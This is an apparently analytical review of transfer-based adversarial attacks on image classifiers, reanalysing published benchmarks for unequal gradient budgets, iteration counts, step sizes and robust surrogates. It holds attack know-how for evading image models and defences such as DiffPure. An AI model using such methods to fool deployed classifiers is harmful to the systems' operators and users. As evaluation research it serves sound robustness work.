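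DI does not always beat VT. DiffPure is a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model before classification. Against it, VT had a success rate of 19.1% and DI 16.1%, with five copies each. Perhaps perturbations that already work under random noise are more likely to survive DiffPure, but Zhao and colleagues did not test that explanation.

### What equal copies leave unequal

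Zhao and colleagues describe VT as adding uniform noise to the image and averaging the gradients. They do not mention Wang and He's correction, which subtracts the gradient of the image itself, so their 68.62% for VT probably measures noisy copies without it, just as their figure for Admix measures mixing without scaling. Their comparison shows that resizing and shifting make better copies than noise does, but not that DI beats VT with the correction.

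The number of copies is also only one of the settings that affect an attack's strength. In the comparison of DI with TI, both used the same number of copies, but DI could shift the image much further. TI moved it by at most two pixels, while DI enlarged it by up to 10%, with padding that leaves room for shifts of about 20 pixels in a 224-pixel image.

This difference may matter more than the resizing. Jiang and Chen tested the two parts of DI separately, using two standard surrogates and three targets. The mean success rate was 47.3% with neither part, 53.0% with resizing only, 57.1% with shifting only and 60.2% with both. DI may thus beat TI partly because it shifts images further, and a version of TI with a wider range of shifts might close some of the gap.

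### Whether input diversity explains the ranking

Zhao and colleagues explain DI's success, like Admix's weakness, by input diversity, the average change in the top class's logit.

The measure has a basic flaw because positive and negative changes cancel. A transformation that raises the logit by 2 for half the copies and lowers it by 2 for the other half has an average change of zero, the same as no transformation. VT's symmetrical noise could produce very different copies and still score close to zero. The standard deviation of the logit would capture this variety better. Comparing the copies' gradients would be better still, since the attack averages gradients and never uses the logit directly.

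The diversity values also predict the results poorly. VT has less than a quarter of SI's diversity but beat it on all four targets in the table above, at both perturbation limits. DI's value is 135 times as large as TI's, but its success rates at 16/255 were only two to seven points higher. The most successful attack has the highest value and the least successful has the lowest, but with only five attacks this is weak support for the diversity explanation. Diversity of some kind may well matter, and the copy-count experiment does not depend on the explanation being right.

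### VT, IR and TAIG against plain averaging

Li and colleagues asked whether VT's correction does anything that plain averaging over noisy copies does not. They asked the same about two other attacks, IR and TAIG, which also compute many gradients per iteration.

IR comes from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020). Changes to different parts of an image can reinforce one another. The interaction between two patches of the perturbation is the effect of both together minus the sum of their separate effects. According to the theory behind IR, perturbations with strong interactions transfer poorly, so the attack penalizes interactions in its loss. To estimate the penalty, it computes gradients with random patches of the perturbation missing.

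TAIG, from *Transferable Adversarial Attack Based on Integrated Gradients* (2022), uses integrated gradients, a method for explaining a classifier's decisions. The method averages the gradients along a path from a black image to the real one, then multiplies each pixel's average by the pixel's value. The result is meant to show how much each pixel contributed to the output. TAIG uses the sign of each pixel's result to determine which way to change that pixel. One version also adds random noise to the points on the path.

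For each attack, Li and colleagues built a baseline with the same type of augmentation but without the attack's special mechanism. VT's baseline averaged gradients over copies with uniform noise, and IR's baseline averaged them over copies with half of the perturbation's patches missing. TAIG's baseline used both darkened copies and noise. Each baseline had as many backward passes per iteration as the attack it was compared with. VT's baseline used 20 backward passes per iteration, or 2,000 per image over the benchmark's 100 iterations.

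Li and colleagues ran the attacks from ten surrogates, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, and averaged the accuracy of the other models on the perturbed images. All three baselines reduced accuracy more than the attacks they were modelled on. This held under the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel value and under a limit on the perturbation's overall size (the square root of the sum of all squared changes). They published these results only as charts, so the size of each difference is unclear.

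The algebra of VT makes the result less surprising. Let n(x) stand for the average gradient of an image's noisy neighbours, and set μ = 1. Leaving out the normalisation, VT's running total after three iterations is

g₃ = ∇J(x₀) + [∇J(x₁) + n(x₀) − ∇J(x₀)] + [∇J(x₂) + n(x₁) − ∇J(x₁)]
  = n(x₀) + n(x₁) + ∇J(x₂)

The earlier plain gradients cancel. Momentum with plain averaging would give n(x₀) + n(x₁) + n(x₂), which differs only in the last term. In the real attack, normalisation makes the cancellation inexact, and without momentum the gradients do not cancel. With the usual settings, VT still resembles plain averaging delayed by one iteration.

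A similar argument applies to the simplest form of TAIG, which averages gradients along a straight path from a black image to the real one and multiplies the average by the pixel values. Pixel values are never negative, so TAIG changes every non-black pixel in the same direction as the plain average would. The gradients come from darkened copies of the image, much like SI's.

Li and colleagues kept VT's original settings, including a noise range of ±1.5ε, but used ±ε for their baseline, uniform-noise augmentation. The narrower range might explain some of the baseline's advantage over VT. An exact comparison would use the same range for both or tune it separately for each.

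Noise helps even with only one copy per iteration, and averaging more copies helps further. In another of Li and colleagues' experiments, ordinary I-FGSM left the targets with a mean accuracy of 91.58%. Adding noise to the single copy lowered this to 89.32% with the same amount of computation.

VT, IR and TAIG can still be effective attacks. VT, for example, greatly improves on MI-FGSM and would help an attacker who can compute 20 gradients per iteration. But simpler attacks with the same number of gradients did at least as well, so the evidence no longer supports crediting that gain to VT's correction. Li and colleagues conclude that augmentation and averaging may be the most effective parts of VT, IR and TAIG.

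IR's theory could be right even if its penalty is unnecessary. A perturbation that still works with half of its patches missing cannot depend much on interactions between them, so dropping patches may reduce interactions without the penalty. Measuring the interactions in perturbations from both IR and its baseline would test this.

### Surrogates on which resizing hurts

The copy-count experiment used a normally trained surrogate. Jiang and Chen found that DI can lower the success rate when the surrogate is adversarially trained. They ran MI-FGSM with and without DI against four ordinary ImageNet models, using ten iterations and a perturbation limit of 16/255. With a standard ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DI raised the mean success rate from 44.0% to 58.6%. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, DI lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7%.

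The harm from DI depends on how the surrogate was trained and is not caused by the target's robustness. With a standard ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DI improved results slightly, by 1.1 to 1.3 points, against adversarially trained targets. With one robust surrogate on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, DI lowered the result by 6.8 points against an ordinary target but made almost no difference (+0.1) against a robust one.

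To vary only the amount of adversarial training, Jiang and Chen used a series of ResNet-50 models that differ in the size of the perturbations seen during training. The target was Swin-B, a vision transformer:

| Perturbation limit in surrogate's training | Success without DI | Success with DI | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 41.2% | 54.2% | +13.0 |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4% | 82.9% | −5.5 |
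| 1/255 | 86.0% | 79.1% | −6.9 |
| 2/255 | 78.4% | 65.9% | −12.5 |
| 4/255 | 62.2% | 51.3% | −10.9 |
| 8/255 | 44.4% | 37.8% | −6.6 |

Here DI became harmful at the smallest amount of adversarial training. Against a second vision transformer the change was less sharp, and DI was clearly harmful only from 2/255 upwards. The table also shows that replacing the standard surrogate with a lightly robust one more than doubled the success rate without any extra gradients during the attack, a much larger gain than the 11 points DI gained from 20 copies.

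Jiang and Chen explain the reversal with the balance of noise and bias. In a simplified model, a surrogate's gradient consists of a steady signal plus random noise, and ρ is the ratio of the signal's squared length to the noise variance. Resizing turns the signal slightly, through an angle with cosine c, and a fraction k of the noise remains relative to the signal. One can then write the alignment between the attack's direction and the original signal as:

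without DI: √( ρ / (ρ + 1) )
with DI: c · √( ρ / (ρ + k) )

They measured ρ at about 1 for the standard ResNet-50 and 37 for the robust one. With illustrative values of c = 0.95 and k = 0.05, DI raises the alignment from 0.71 to 0.93 for the standard model but lowers it from 0.99 to 0.95 for the robust one. The robust model has hardly any noise to remove, so the change in direction lowers the alignment more than the noise reduction raises it.

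Their measurements agree with this account for most models. Averaging over 20 DI copies reduced the variance of the gradient on all six standard surrogates and increased it on eight of nine robust ones, while the bias was similar in both groups. The exception is the model trained at 8/255, whose noisy gradient should make DI helpful, but DI lowered its result by 6.6 points. Real DI gradients also differ greatly from the simplified model, so the formula shows how a reversal could occur but doesn't establish that this is the cause.

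More copies do not seem to solve the problem. In one test, Jiang and Chen added DI to SSA, an attack that alters the image's frequency content, and averaged 20 random draws in each iteration. DI still lowered the success rate from 54.1% to 47.5% with a robust surrogate, but raised it from 73.8% to 81.6% with a standard one. Most of the harm comes from resizing, which lowered the success rate on robust surrogates by an average of 9.7 points when tested separately, compared with 2.3 for shifting. Someone who tests a defence with a robust surrogate should therefore at least try the attack without DI, or risk overestimating the defence.

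### How far DI's lead extends

Even on standard surrogates, DI's benefit varies with the software, so no single figure can describe it. Jiang and Chen tested attacks from ResNet-50 on Swin-B with two code libraries. DI raised MI-FGSM's success rate from 40.9% to 54.1% in one library and from 23.9% to 24.1% in the other. The libraries have different defaults for iteration count, step size and image preparation, and Jiang and Chen warn against comparing results between them.

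The copy-count experiment, in which DI came first, also covered only techniques published between 2018 and 2021. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (Liu and Wang, 2025) tested newer ones with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ten iterations and a perturbation limit of 16/255. BSR cuts the image into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them. SID reduces the image to several scales and places the results at random positions. The mean success rates over the 17 models and defences other than the surrogate were 37.5% for DI, 41.3% for VT, 65.3% for BSR and 73.6% for SID.

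Liu and Wang kept each attack's default settings, so VT's lead of about four points over DI again comes from an unequal comparison. Extra copies may also contribute to the much larger leads of BSR and SID, but copies alone are unlikely to explain them. If DI gained 11 points from 20 copies here, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' example, it would overtake VT at its default settings but still trail BSR by about 17 points.

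## Running attacks for ten iterations or three hundred

Some attacks reach their highest success rate within ten iterations and then get worse, while others are still improving at that point. Giving every attack the same number of iterations can therefore favour either group, depending on the number chosen.

### When attacks peak

Zhao and colleagues measured how an attack's success rate on the target model changes as the attack runs longer. Three of their attacks change only the update rule: MI (MI-FGSM), NI (NI-FGSM) and a variant called PI. All three converged within ten iterations. Running them longer did not reliably raise the success rate and sometimes lowered it. The pattern was the same with three other surrogates, and against a vision transformer and PubDef, a model trained to resist transfer attacks. Attacks that change the input, the loss or the surrogate had not converged after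 ten iterations.

The decline is a form of overfitting, the problem that momentum was meant to reduce. Further steps still raise the surrogate's loss, but the gain no longer transfers to the target. This doesn't show in the success rate on the surrogate, which stays near 100%.

A comparison of MI with DI on a plain back-end can therefore be unfair to either attack, depending on the number of iterations. MI performs best at ten iterations, before DI has converged. By a hundred, DI has had time to converge, but MI's performance may have declined.

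Stopping early can reverse a ranking, as Liu and colleagues found when they tested an attack called RAP. Before each step, RAP searches for the perturbation that would weaken the attack most, adds it to the image and computes the gradient there. The search uses most of the gradient evaluations. With 40 backward passes, RAP had a mean success rate of 5.4% over ten targets, compared with 8.0% for PGD. With 400 passes, RAP reached 9.7%. Liu and colleagues did not run PGD for 400 passes, but its success rate had fallen from 8.2% at ten passes to 8.0% at 40, so it would probably not have matched RAP.

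Zhao and colleagues used 10 iterations for MI, NI and PI and 50 for the other iterative attacks. This lets each attack run for about as long as it needs, but the amount of computation still differs: DI with five copies uses 250 gradient evaluations, while MI uses 10. That difference partly explains why DI's success rate on DenseNet-121 is 99.0% and MI's is 85.7%. More iterations would not have helped MI, though averaging over more copies might have.

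In their 2026 rerun, Wang and colleagues used ten iterations for all untargeted attacks. Ten may be enough for the input attacks, because they ran on a momentum back-end, which may make them converge sooner. Zhao and colleagues tested each input technique without momentum, so their curves can't show whether ten iterations are enough with it.

Liu and Wang give ten iterations as their common setting, but their detailed list includes exceptions. It has 300 iterations for LinBP, which changes how gradients flow back through the surrogate, and 100 for the feature-based attack ILPD.

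### How far NI and PI look ahead

MI, NI and PI differ in where they compute the gradient that they add to the running total. With the decay factor μ set to 1, the three points are:

MI: xₜ
NI: xₜ + α · gₜ
PI: xₜ + α · ∇J(xₜ₋₁, y)

Before computing each gradient, NI jumps ahead in the direction of the sum of all gradients so far, while PI uses only the latest one. PI therefore responds immediately when the gradient changes direction. For example, if the gradients for one pixel value have been 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2, they add up to 1.0, so NI raises the value by α. PI lowers it by 0.2α because the latest gradient was negative.

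These are the success rates after ten iterations with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a limit of 16/255:

| Target | MI | NI | PI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 85.7% | 87.2% | 92.1% |
| VGG-19 | 78.1% | 82.7% | 87.7% |
| Inception v3 | 55.8% | 60.4% | 66.0% |
| Vision transformer | 31.4% | 31.1% | 33.3% |

PI ranks first on every target, including at 8/255. NI beats MI on three of the four targets, but Zhao and colleagues found that this advantage lasts only for the early iterations. Researchers who tested NI for only ten iterations would therefore report an improvement that disappears in a longer run.

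To find out why NI falls behind, they varied the number of past gradients that determine the jump, from 1 (which is PI) to 100 (which is NI). The success rate was highest at 1 and fell as the number grew. NI has at most nine past gradients to add up in a ten-iteration run, so most of this effect doesn't appear in the usual short tests.

One possible reason is the length of the jump. If 100 gradients of equal size all pointed the same way, NI would jump 100 times as far as PI and compute the next gradient far from the image. Another is that old gradients are out of date. The experiment changes both at once. To separate them, it would need to fix the length of the jump and vary the number of gradients.

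PI may also require more computation. An implementation that follows the formula literally computes two gradients per iteration, one at the jump point and one at the image for use in the next jump, while MI computes only one. Doubling MI's iterations would not close the gap, though, because MI has already converged by the tenth.

The name PI is ambiguous because Wang and colleagues' rerun uses "PI-FGSM" for a different attack, which takes the part of a pixel's change that exceeds the perturbation limit and spreads it over the surrounding pixels.

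### Targeted attacks

With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack can succeed with any of 999 wrong labels, while a targeted one needs a particular label. Zhao and colleagues argue that untargeted attacks exploit a model's sensitivity to small changes, and that many directions work, even random ones. A targeted attack, they argue, has to put features of the chosen class into the perturbation, so it needs a much more accurate direction.

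As targeted attacks, MI and NI never reached a 3% success rate and still declined when they ran too long. PI did not decline, and it ended at 9.4% on average. The same attack can therefore need a short run when it is untargeted and a long run when it is targeted. A limit of ten iterations would have hidden much of PI's advantage as a targeted attack.

*On Success and Simplicity* (2021), an earlier paper by Zhengyu Zhao, Zhuoran Liu and Martha Larson, re-examined targeted transfer attacks. Zhao and colleagues cite it as one of the works showing that using unreasonably few iterations is a major pitfall in evaluating robustness. They also cite it for the logit loss, which raises the target class's raw score directly instead of using cross-entropy.

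The choice of loss matters more in a long targeted run. Let p be the probability that the surrogate assigns to the chosen class. A targeted attack lowers −log p, and the derivative of this loss with respect to the class's raw score z is:

∂(−log p)/∂z = p − 1

The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the target class's logit, z, is p − 1, where p is the surrogate's probability for that class. This is −0.99 when p is 0.01, but only −0.01 when p is 0.99, so the gradient almost vanishes once the surrogate is confident in the target class. If the attack adds up raw gradients, the later ones have very little influence on its direction. The logit loss is −z, so its derivative is always −1. Dividing each gradient by its size, as MI-FGSM does, also keeps the later ones from fading, though it doesn't change their direction.

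Wang and colleagues follow the practice of longer runs for targeted attacks, using 300 iterations instead of 10.

### The link with step size

Changing the number of iterations often changes the step size, because many studies set the step to α = ε/T, where ε is the perturbation limit and T is the number of iterations. With the usual ε of 16, raising T from 10 to 300 reduces the step from 1.6 to about 0.053.

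Suppose an attack raises a certain pixel value in 70% of its iterations and lowers it in the other 30%:

| Iterations | Step | Steps up | Steps down | Total distance moved | Final change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 7 | 3 | 16 | +6.4 |
| 300 | 0.053 | 210 | 90 | 16 | +6.4 |
| 300 | 1.6 | 210 | 90 | up to 480 | at or near +16 |

Under the ε/T rule, the longer attack recomputes the gradient more often but moves no further than the short one. With a fixed step of 1.6, the net change would be 192 without clipping, so the value soon reaches the limit and stays close to it. The two longer attacks in the table both use 300 iterations but produce very different perturbations.

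Wang and colleagues define I-FGSM with a step size of ε/T but give a single step size of 1.6/255 for their experiments. If they used it for both untargeted and targeted attacks, the untargeted ones match the first row and the targeted ones match the last row.

The step-size rule also affects how many runs a success curve needs. With a fixed step, one run of 300 iterations provides every point on the curve, because the image after iteration 10 is the same as in a run that stops there. With the ε/T rule, every point needs its own run, because an attack planned for 300 iterations has moved each pixel value by at most 0.53 after the tenth.

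Although MI-FGSM does not benefit from more of its usual steps, extra iterations can help a momentum attack that uses them differently. GI-FGSM first takes several large steps to build up momentum, which is meant to help it escape poor local maxima. In Wang and colleagues' rerun, it fooled Inception v3 49.1% of the time, compared with 37.4% for MI-FGSM.

### LI-Boost and 300 iterations of MI-FGSM

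An equal-compute control gives the older attack as many gradient evaluations as the new one. Liu and Wang ran one for their own method, LI-Boost, but the result is hard to interpret because MI-FGSM peaks early.

LI-Boost shifts the perturbation while leaving the photograph in place. TI, by contrast, shifts both together. If part of a perturbation covers a dog's ear, LI-Boost tests what happens when that part lies a few pixels to the side of the ear. In each iteration it averages 30 gradients:

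ḡ = (1/30) · Σₙ ∇J( x + shiftₙ(δ), y ),  n = 1, …, 30

Here x is the original photograph and δ is the perturbation. The shifts are random, up to six pixels in each direction, and smaller shifts are more likely. Liu and Wang argue that a perturbation that still works after a small shift depends less on features specific to the surrogate model.

LI-Boost computes 30 gradients in each of ten iterations, or 300 in total, while MI-FGSM normally computes 10. To test whether the extra computation explains the gain, Liu and Wang also ran MI-FGSM for 300 iterations. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, MI-FGSM's success rate on Inception v3 fell from 34.5% to 30.4%, while LI-Boost with MI-FGSM reached 45.3%. On the other targets, the longer run improved MI-FGSM's success rate negligibly or lowered it slightly. Liu and Wang conclude that LI-Boost's gain comes from its objective rather than the additional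 gradients.

The first half of the control's result, that taking more steps does not make MI-FGSM as strong as LI-Boost, is sound. With 5,000 test images, the drop is too large to be sampling noise. Liu and Wang do not give the step size of the longer run. Their general rule, ε/T, would make it 0.053/255, and a fixed step might have led to a somewhat different figure.

But the control does not rule out gradient averaging as the explanation. LI-Boost used its 300 gradients to make ten well-averaged steps. MI-FGSM uses one gradient per step, so it had to take 300 steps, and it was already known to overfit when run for that long. The extra computation made the baseline weaker than it was at ten iterations. An attacker limited to 300 gradients and these two versions of MI-FGSM would choose the ten-iteration version and get the 34.5%.

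A closer control would keep ten iterations and average 30 gradients in each, without shifting the perturbation. The gradients would have to come from copies of the image that differ in some other way, such as by random noise, because identical copies have the same gradient. Liu and Wang chose MI-FGSM because it has no mechanism besides momentum, but that also means it cannot use 30 gradients in one step.

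Their other experiments help to fill this gap. All the attacks below use ResNet-50 as the surrogate and MI-FGSM as the back-end:

| Attack | Gradient evaluations | Inception v3 | Mean of 17 other models and defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, 10 iterations | 10 | 34.5% | 24.6% |
| MI-FGSM, 300 iterations | 300 | 30.4% | not reported |
| DI | 10 | 52.4% | 37.5% |
| VT | 210 | 54.4% | 41.3% |
| LI-Boost | 300 | 45.3% | 34.5% |

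VT beat LI-Boost on all 17 models and defences while using fewer gradients. DI, with one copy per iteration and a thirtieth of LI-Boost's gradients, beat it on 14 of the 17. VT works much like plain averaging over noisy copies, so a control that averages noisy copies might well have matched LI-Boost. When the surrogate was FasterNet or the vision transformer Swin, however, LI-Boost beat VT on four of eight targets.

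These comparisons hold LI-Boost to a stricter standard than the paper's own claim does, because Liu and Wang offer it as an addition to other attacks, not a replacement. Adding it to DI raised the mean from 37.5% to 47.6%. But the combination also uses up to 30 times as many gradients, and in Zhao and colleagues' example, DI gained 11 points just from using 20 copies instead of one. The two experiments used different models and numbers of iterations, so the similarity is only suggestive. Still, the example shows that extra copies alone can produce a gain of ten points.

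Liu and Wang also varied LI-Boost's settings. Success rose considerably as they increased the number of gradients per iteration, though the gains diminished beyond 30. The amount of computation therefore affects LI-Boost's success, even if running MI-FGSM for longer is a poor use of it. Averaging would produce the same curve, so the curve doesn't show that LI-Boost needs many samples to estimate its objective well.

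Another test compared three ways to draw the shifts. Favouring small shifts worked better than drawing all distances with equal probability, which was the worst of the three but still much better than MI-FGSM alone. So some of the gain must depend on which shifts are drawn, not only on the number of gradients. The test does not show how shifting compares with noise or resizing.

Attacks that already average many gradients provide better evidence for LI-Boost. BSR, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, uses 20 copies per iteration. If LI-Boost only supplied more copies, it should help BSR much less than it helps DI, because each extra copy helps less than the one before. Yet it raised BSR's mean over the 17 models and defences from 65.3% to 74.8%, nearly as large a gain as DI's. Liu and Wang did not test BSR with several hundred copies, which would be the right control.

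The TI result is evidence in the other direction, since LI-Boost added an average of only 4.5 points to TI over the eight ordinary targets, compared with 13.4 to MI-FGSM. TI smooths the gradient with a kernel, which could already do part of what LI-Boost does.

Liu and Wang also measured "local invariance", the share of shifted perturbations that still fool the surrogate. LI-Boost raised it from 0.24 to 0.41 for MI-FGSM, as intended. But local invariance poorly predicts how well different attacks transfer. Without LI-Boost, BPA, which changes the backward pass through the surrogate, had a local invariance of only 0.36, yet its mean success rate over nine models including the surrogate was 69.7%, compared with 47.8% for MI-FGSM with LI-Boost.

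Shifting the perturbation probably helps beyond the effect of averaging gradients, given the results for BSR and for the different shift distributions. Its share of the gain is unknown without a baseline that averages the same number of gradients.

Attacks that compute the same number of gradients can also differ in running time. The 30 gradients within an iteration are independent, so a graphics processor can compute many of them at once, but the iterations have to run one after another. Adding LI-Boost to MI-FGSM multiplied the number of gradients by 30 but the time per image only by eight, from 0.37 to 2.97 seconds.

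### The PGD control for BMAT

Liu and colleagues ran a similar control for BMAT, the method that learns a starting perturbation and temporarily adapts the surrogate. They tested classification on ImageNet, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ten targets.

They compared PGD at 10, 20 and 40 iterations with two versions of BMAT. One learns the starting perturbation in two rounds of five steps and then attacks for ten, which makes 20 steps. The other uses three rounds of ten steps and the same final attack, which makes 40. Averaging over the ten targets gives these success rates:

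| Steps | PGD | BMAT with PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.4% | not reported |
| 20 | 14.1% | 17.2% |
| 40 | 13.7% | 18.6% |

PGD's results barely change between 10 and 40 iterations, so a longer run cannot explain BMAT's gain. Liu and colleagues report a gain of 41.45% at 40 iterations, which is the average of the relative improvements on the individual targets. In percentage points, the gain is 4.9.

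The step counts include the steps that change the perturbation but not the calculation that updates the starting point after each round, so the budgets match less closely than the counts do. In a separate comparison at 40 backward passes each, BMAT took 4.64 seconds and PGD took 3.15, and BMAT used about two and a half times as much memory. Liu and colleagues' main experiments also gave BMAT feedback from a second model, Inception v3. BMAT still beat PGD when they replaced that model with randomly varied copies of ResNet-50, so it doesn't need a second architecture to beat PGD.

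As with LI-Boost, the baseline's extra budget could only go toward more steps. PGD has neither momentum nor averaging, and momentum alone would have made a large difference without requiring more gradients. In the same paper's main results, MI-FGSM averaged 20.9% over the ten targets, compared with 18.6% for BMAT with PGD at 40 steps. MI-FGSM probably used only ten steps, since the PGD figures in those results are identical to the ten-iteration figures in the control.

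Adding BMAT to MI-FGSM raised the average further, to 29.2%, so BMAT can still help someone who already uses momentum. But Liu and colleagues did not give MI-FGSM a larger budget to match. They also compared BMAT with a stronger attack that combines DI and momentum, which averaged 39.5% in 0.35 seconds per image. The faster version of BMAT, which uses only ResNet-50, averaged 46.5% in 1.49 seconds. The obvious control would be to give the DI attack about four copies per iteration, which would use much of the extra time for averaging instead of more steps.

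## New attacks tested on weak and strong baselines

An old attack can be made harder to beat by giving it more computation or by combining it with the best existing techniques. In the second case, the test is whether adding the new attack to the combination still improves the result. This stacked comparison has the same design as Admix with SI against SI alone, but with a much stronger attack in SI's place. Li and colleagues ran it on 16 attacks in their benchmark, TA-Bench. Some attacks that had looked excellent on a plain back-end added nothing to the strong one or weakened it, and a few that had looked useless on the plain back-end were among the best on the strong one.

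### How TA-Bench built its strong back-end

TA-Bench implements more than 30 attacks and uses ten ImageNet models: five convolutional networks, four vision transformers and MLP-Mixer. Each model serves in turn as the surrogate, with the other nine as targets. The test set contains 5,000 images that all ten models classify correctly. Attacks run for 100 iterations with a fixed step of 1/255 and a perturbation limit of 8/255. The score is the targets' mean accuracy, so a lower score means a stronger attack. For attacks that work on all ten surrogates, Li and colleagues average the score over them.

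To find a strong back-end, they searched over combinations of input techniques and optimisers. An attack could start from the original image or a random point nearby, and take plain steps or use MI, NI or PI. Noise, patch dropping, DI and TI could each be on or off, and the attack could use SI, Admix or neither. These choices allow 384 combinations.

The combination from the earlier Admix comparison (noise, patch dropping, DI, TI and PI) performed best. It applies all four transformations to a single copy of the image in each iteration.

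| Back-end | Mean accuracy of the targets |
|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 91.58% |
| MI-FGSM | 87.64% |
| Noise, patch dropping, DI and TI, with MI | 42.46% |
| The same four, with NI | 42.45% |
| The same four, with PI | 42.42% |

The version with MI computes one gradient per iteration, as I-FGSM does. An attacker can therefore more than halve the targets' accuracy without extra gradient evaluations, so I-FGSM is a very weak baseline for a new attack.

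The choice of optimiser hardly matters once the four transformations are in place. Li and colleagues also ran the search with a limit on the perturbation's overall size instead of on each pixel value. Under that limit, the four transformations left a mean accuracy of 56.09% without momentum and 55.61% with PI.

### NAA

The clearest example of a vanishing gain is NAA, a feature-based attack that Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, designed to target the neurons that matter most to the surrogate's decision. It picks a middle layer and estimates how much each neuron there contributes to the output:

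Aⱼ ≈ (yⱼ − y′ⱼ) · (1/n) · Σₘ ∂F/∂yⱼ(xₘ),  m = 1, …, n

Here yⱼ is the neuron's activation for the photograph, y′ⱼ is its activation for a black image, and F is the model's output. The xₘ are n = 30 images that go in steps from black to the photograph. If a neuron's activation is 3 for the photograph and 1 for the black image, and the average gradient is 0.5, its contribution is 1. A second neuron with activations of 2 and 0 and an average gradient of −0.3 contributes −0.6.

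The attack keeps the average gradients fixed and changes the pixels to lower the sum of all contributions. This suppresses the first neuron, which supports the current classification, and strengthens the second, which opposes it. An exact calculation would take nearly a million gradient operations for each of the 30 images. Zhang and colleagues reduced this to one per image by assuming that the gradients before and after the chosen layer are uncorrelated, so NAA needs only 30 extra passes before its first iteration.

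On the I-FGSM back-end, NAA lowered the targets' mean accuracy by almost 19 points, from 91.58% to 72.65%, the best result of any attack that changes the loss or the backward pass and runs on all ten surrogates. On the strong back-end, accuracy was 42.60% with NAA and 42.42% without it, so NAA gave no improvement. The gap was wider with a perturbation limit of 16/255, where NAA lowered accuracy by 39 points on the I-FGSM back-end and raised it by 0.2 points on the strong one.

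A difference of 0.18 points is best treated as a tie, because repeating the attack seems to move the average by about as much as adding NAA did. For the limit on overall size, TA-Bench lists the strong back-end twice, with a mean accuracy of 55.61% in the search results and 55.46% in the main comparison.

Despite the tie, NAA's effect on the strong back-end also varied by surrogate. It strengthened the attack on Inception v3, where accuracy fell from 58.62% to 54.66%, and on MLP-Mixer, where it fell from 46.60% to 41.28%. On ResNet-50, it weakened the attack, raising accuracy from 35.70% to 38.04%. FIA, an earlier attack that also weights neurons by importance, did much worse overall. On average, it gained 11.5 points on the plain back-end and lost 11.7 on the strong one.

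Zhang and colleagues had not relied on a plain back-end alone. They tested NAA with MI-FGSM, and then again after adding DI and the patch-wise attack that spreads excess perturbation over neighbouring pixels. These are NAA's leads over the back-end alone, averaged over the targets, with Inception v3 as the surrogate:

| Targets | NAA's lead with MI-FGSM | NAA's lead after adding the two techniques |
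|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary models | 43.6 points | 23.4 points |
| Five adversarially trained models | 34.8 points | 33.9 points |

On ordinary targets, adding two techniques cut the lead almost in half. Part of that drop may be a ceiling effect, because NAA's success rates there were already between 84% and 89%. A ceiling effect can't explain the result in TA-Bench, where the targets still classified 42% of the images correctly. The more likely reason is that input transformations and NAA both make the perturbation less dependent on the surrogate's peculiarities, so adding one helps less when the attack already uses the other.

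NAA's lead on the adversarially trained models hardly changed, so the overlap may be specific to ordinary targets. TA-Bench's results on its three adversarially trained targets neither confirm this nor rule it out, because neither attack had much effect on them. Their accuracy was 94.72% under the strong back-end and 94.27% with NAA added.

### RFA and MoreBayesian

Four of the 16 attacks replace the surrogate instead of changing how it is used. One of them, RFA, comes from *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, in which Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) used adversarial training with very small perturbations to make a ResNet-50 "slightly robust". Their explanation is that such a model relies on features that ordinary networks of every kind share to some extent. But a very robust model ignores many of the fragile features that ordinary targets depend on, so attacks computed on it don't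 alter those features.

MoreBayesian was introduced by the same four researchers who built TA-Bench. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, replace the surrogate's fixed weights with a probability distribution centred on them. At each iteration, the attack draws new weights and computes the gradient on the resulting model:

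gradient = ∇J( xₜ, y; wₜ ),  wₜ drawn from N(ŵ, Σ)

Here ŵ is the centre of the distribution and Σ determines how far the weights vary around it. Random changes to the weights can make a model less accurate, so the method first fine-tunes ŵ to keep the loss low even under the worst small change to the weights.

A small experiment on CIFAR-10 separates the effects of these steps. With I-FGSM and a ResNet-18 surrogate, the mean success rate over six targets was 43.1% with fixed weights and 57.4% with weights drawn at random around the original ones. Fine-tuning raised it to 79.0%, and learning Σ from data raised it to 83.4%. Drawing new weights is like drawing a new transformation in DI, except that it varies the model instead of the image.

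The other two are LGV, which retrains the surrogate at a high learning rate and collects the models it passes through, and DRA, which fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients push images away from the distribution of ordinary photographs. TA-Bench compares all four with a standard ResNet-50:

| Surrogate | Accuracy, plain back-end | Gain over standard | Accuracy, strong back-end | Gain over standard |
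|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 87.79% | – | 35.70% | – |
| RFA | 47.49% | 40.30 | 43.00% | −7.30 |
| DRA | 48.55% | 39.24 | 51.10% | −15.40 |
| MoreBayesian | 63.40% | 24.39 | 27.09% | 8.61 |
| LGV | 74.84% | 12.95 | 31.82% | 3.88 |

The two best surrogates on the plain back-end rank last on the strong one. Someone who chose RFA for its 40-point gain and then added the usual input techniques would get a weaker attack than with the standard model.

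The strong back-end improved the standard surrogate by 52 points but RFA by less than five, and it made DRA worse. The DI in the back-end may partly explain RFA's small gain, since Jiang and Chen found that DI tends to weaken attacks from adversarially trained surrogates. A back-end without resizing might suit RFA better, although RFA would need to gain more than seven points to catch up with the standard surrogate.

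RFA's reversal also depends on the perturbation limit and the targets:

| Targets and perturbation limit | Standard, plain | RFA, plain | Standard, strong | RFA, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine ordinary models, 8/255 | 87.79% | 47.49% | 35.70% | 43.00% |
| Fifteen further ordinary models, 8/255 | 89.95% | 63.93% | 52.38% | 62.08% |
| Nine ordinary models, 16/255 | 76.99% | 15.18% | 15.30% | 9.67% |
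| Three adversarially trained models, 8/255 | 95.57% | 91.83% | 94.17% | 86.37% |

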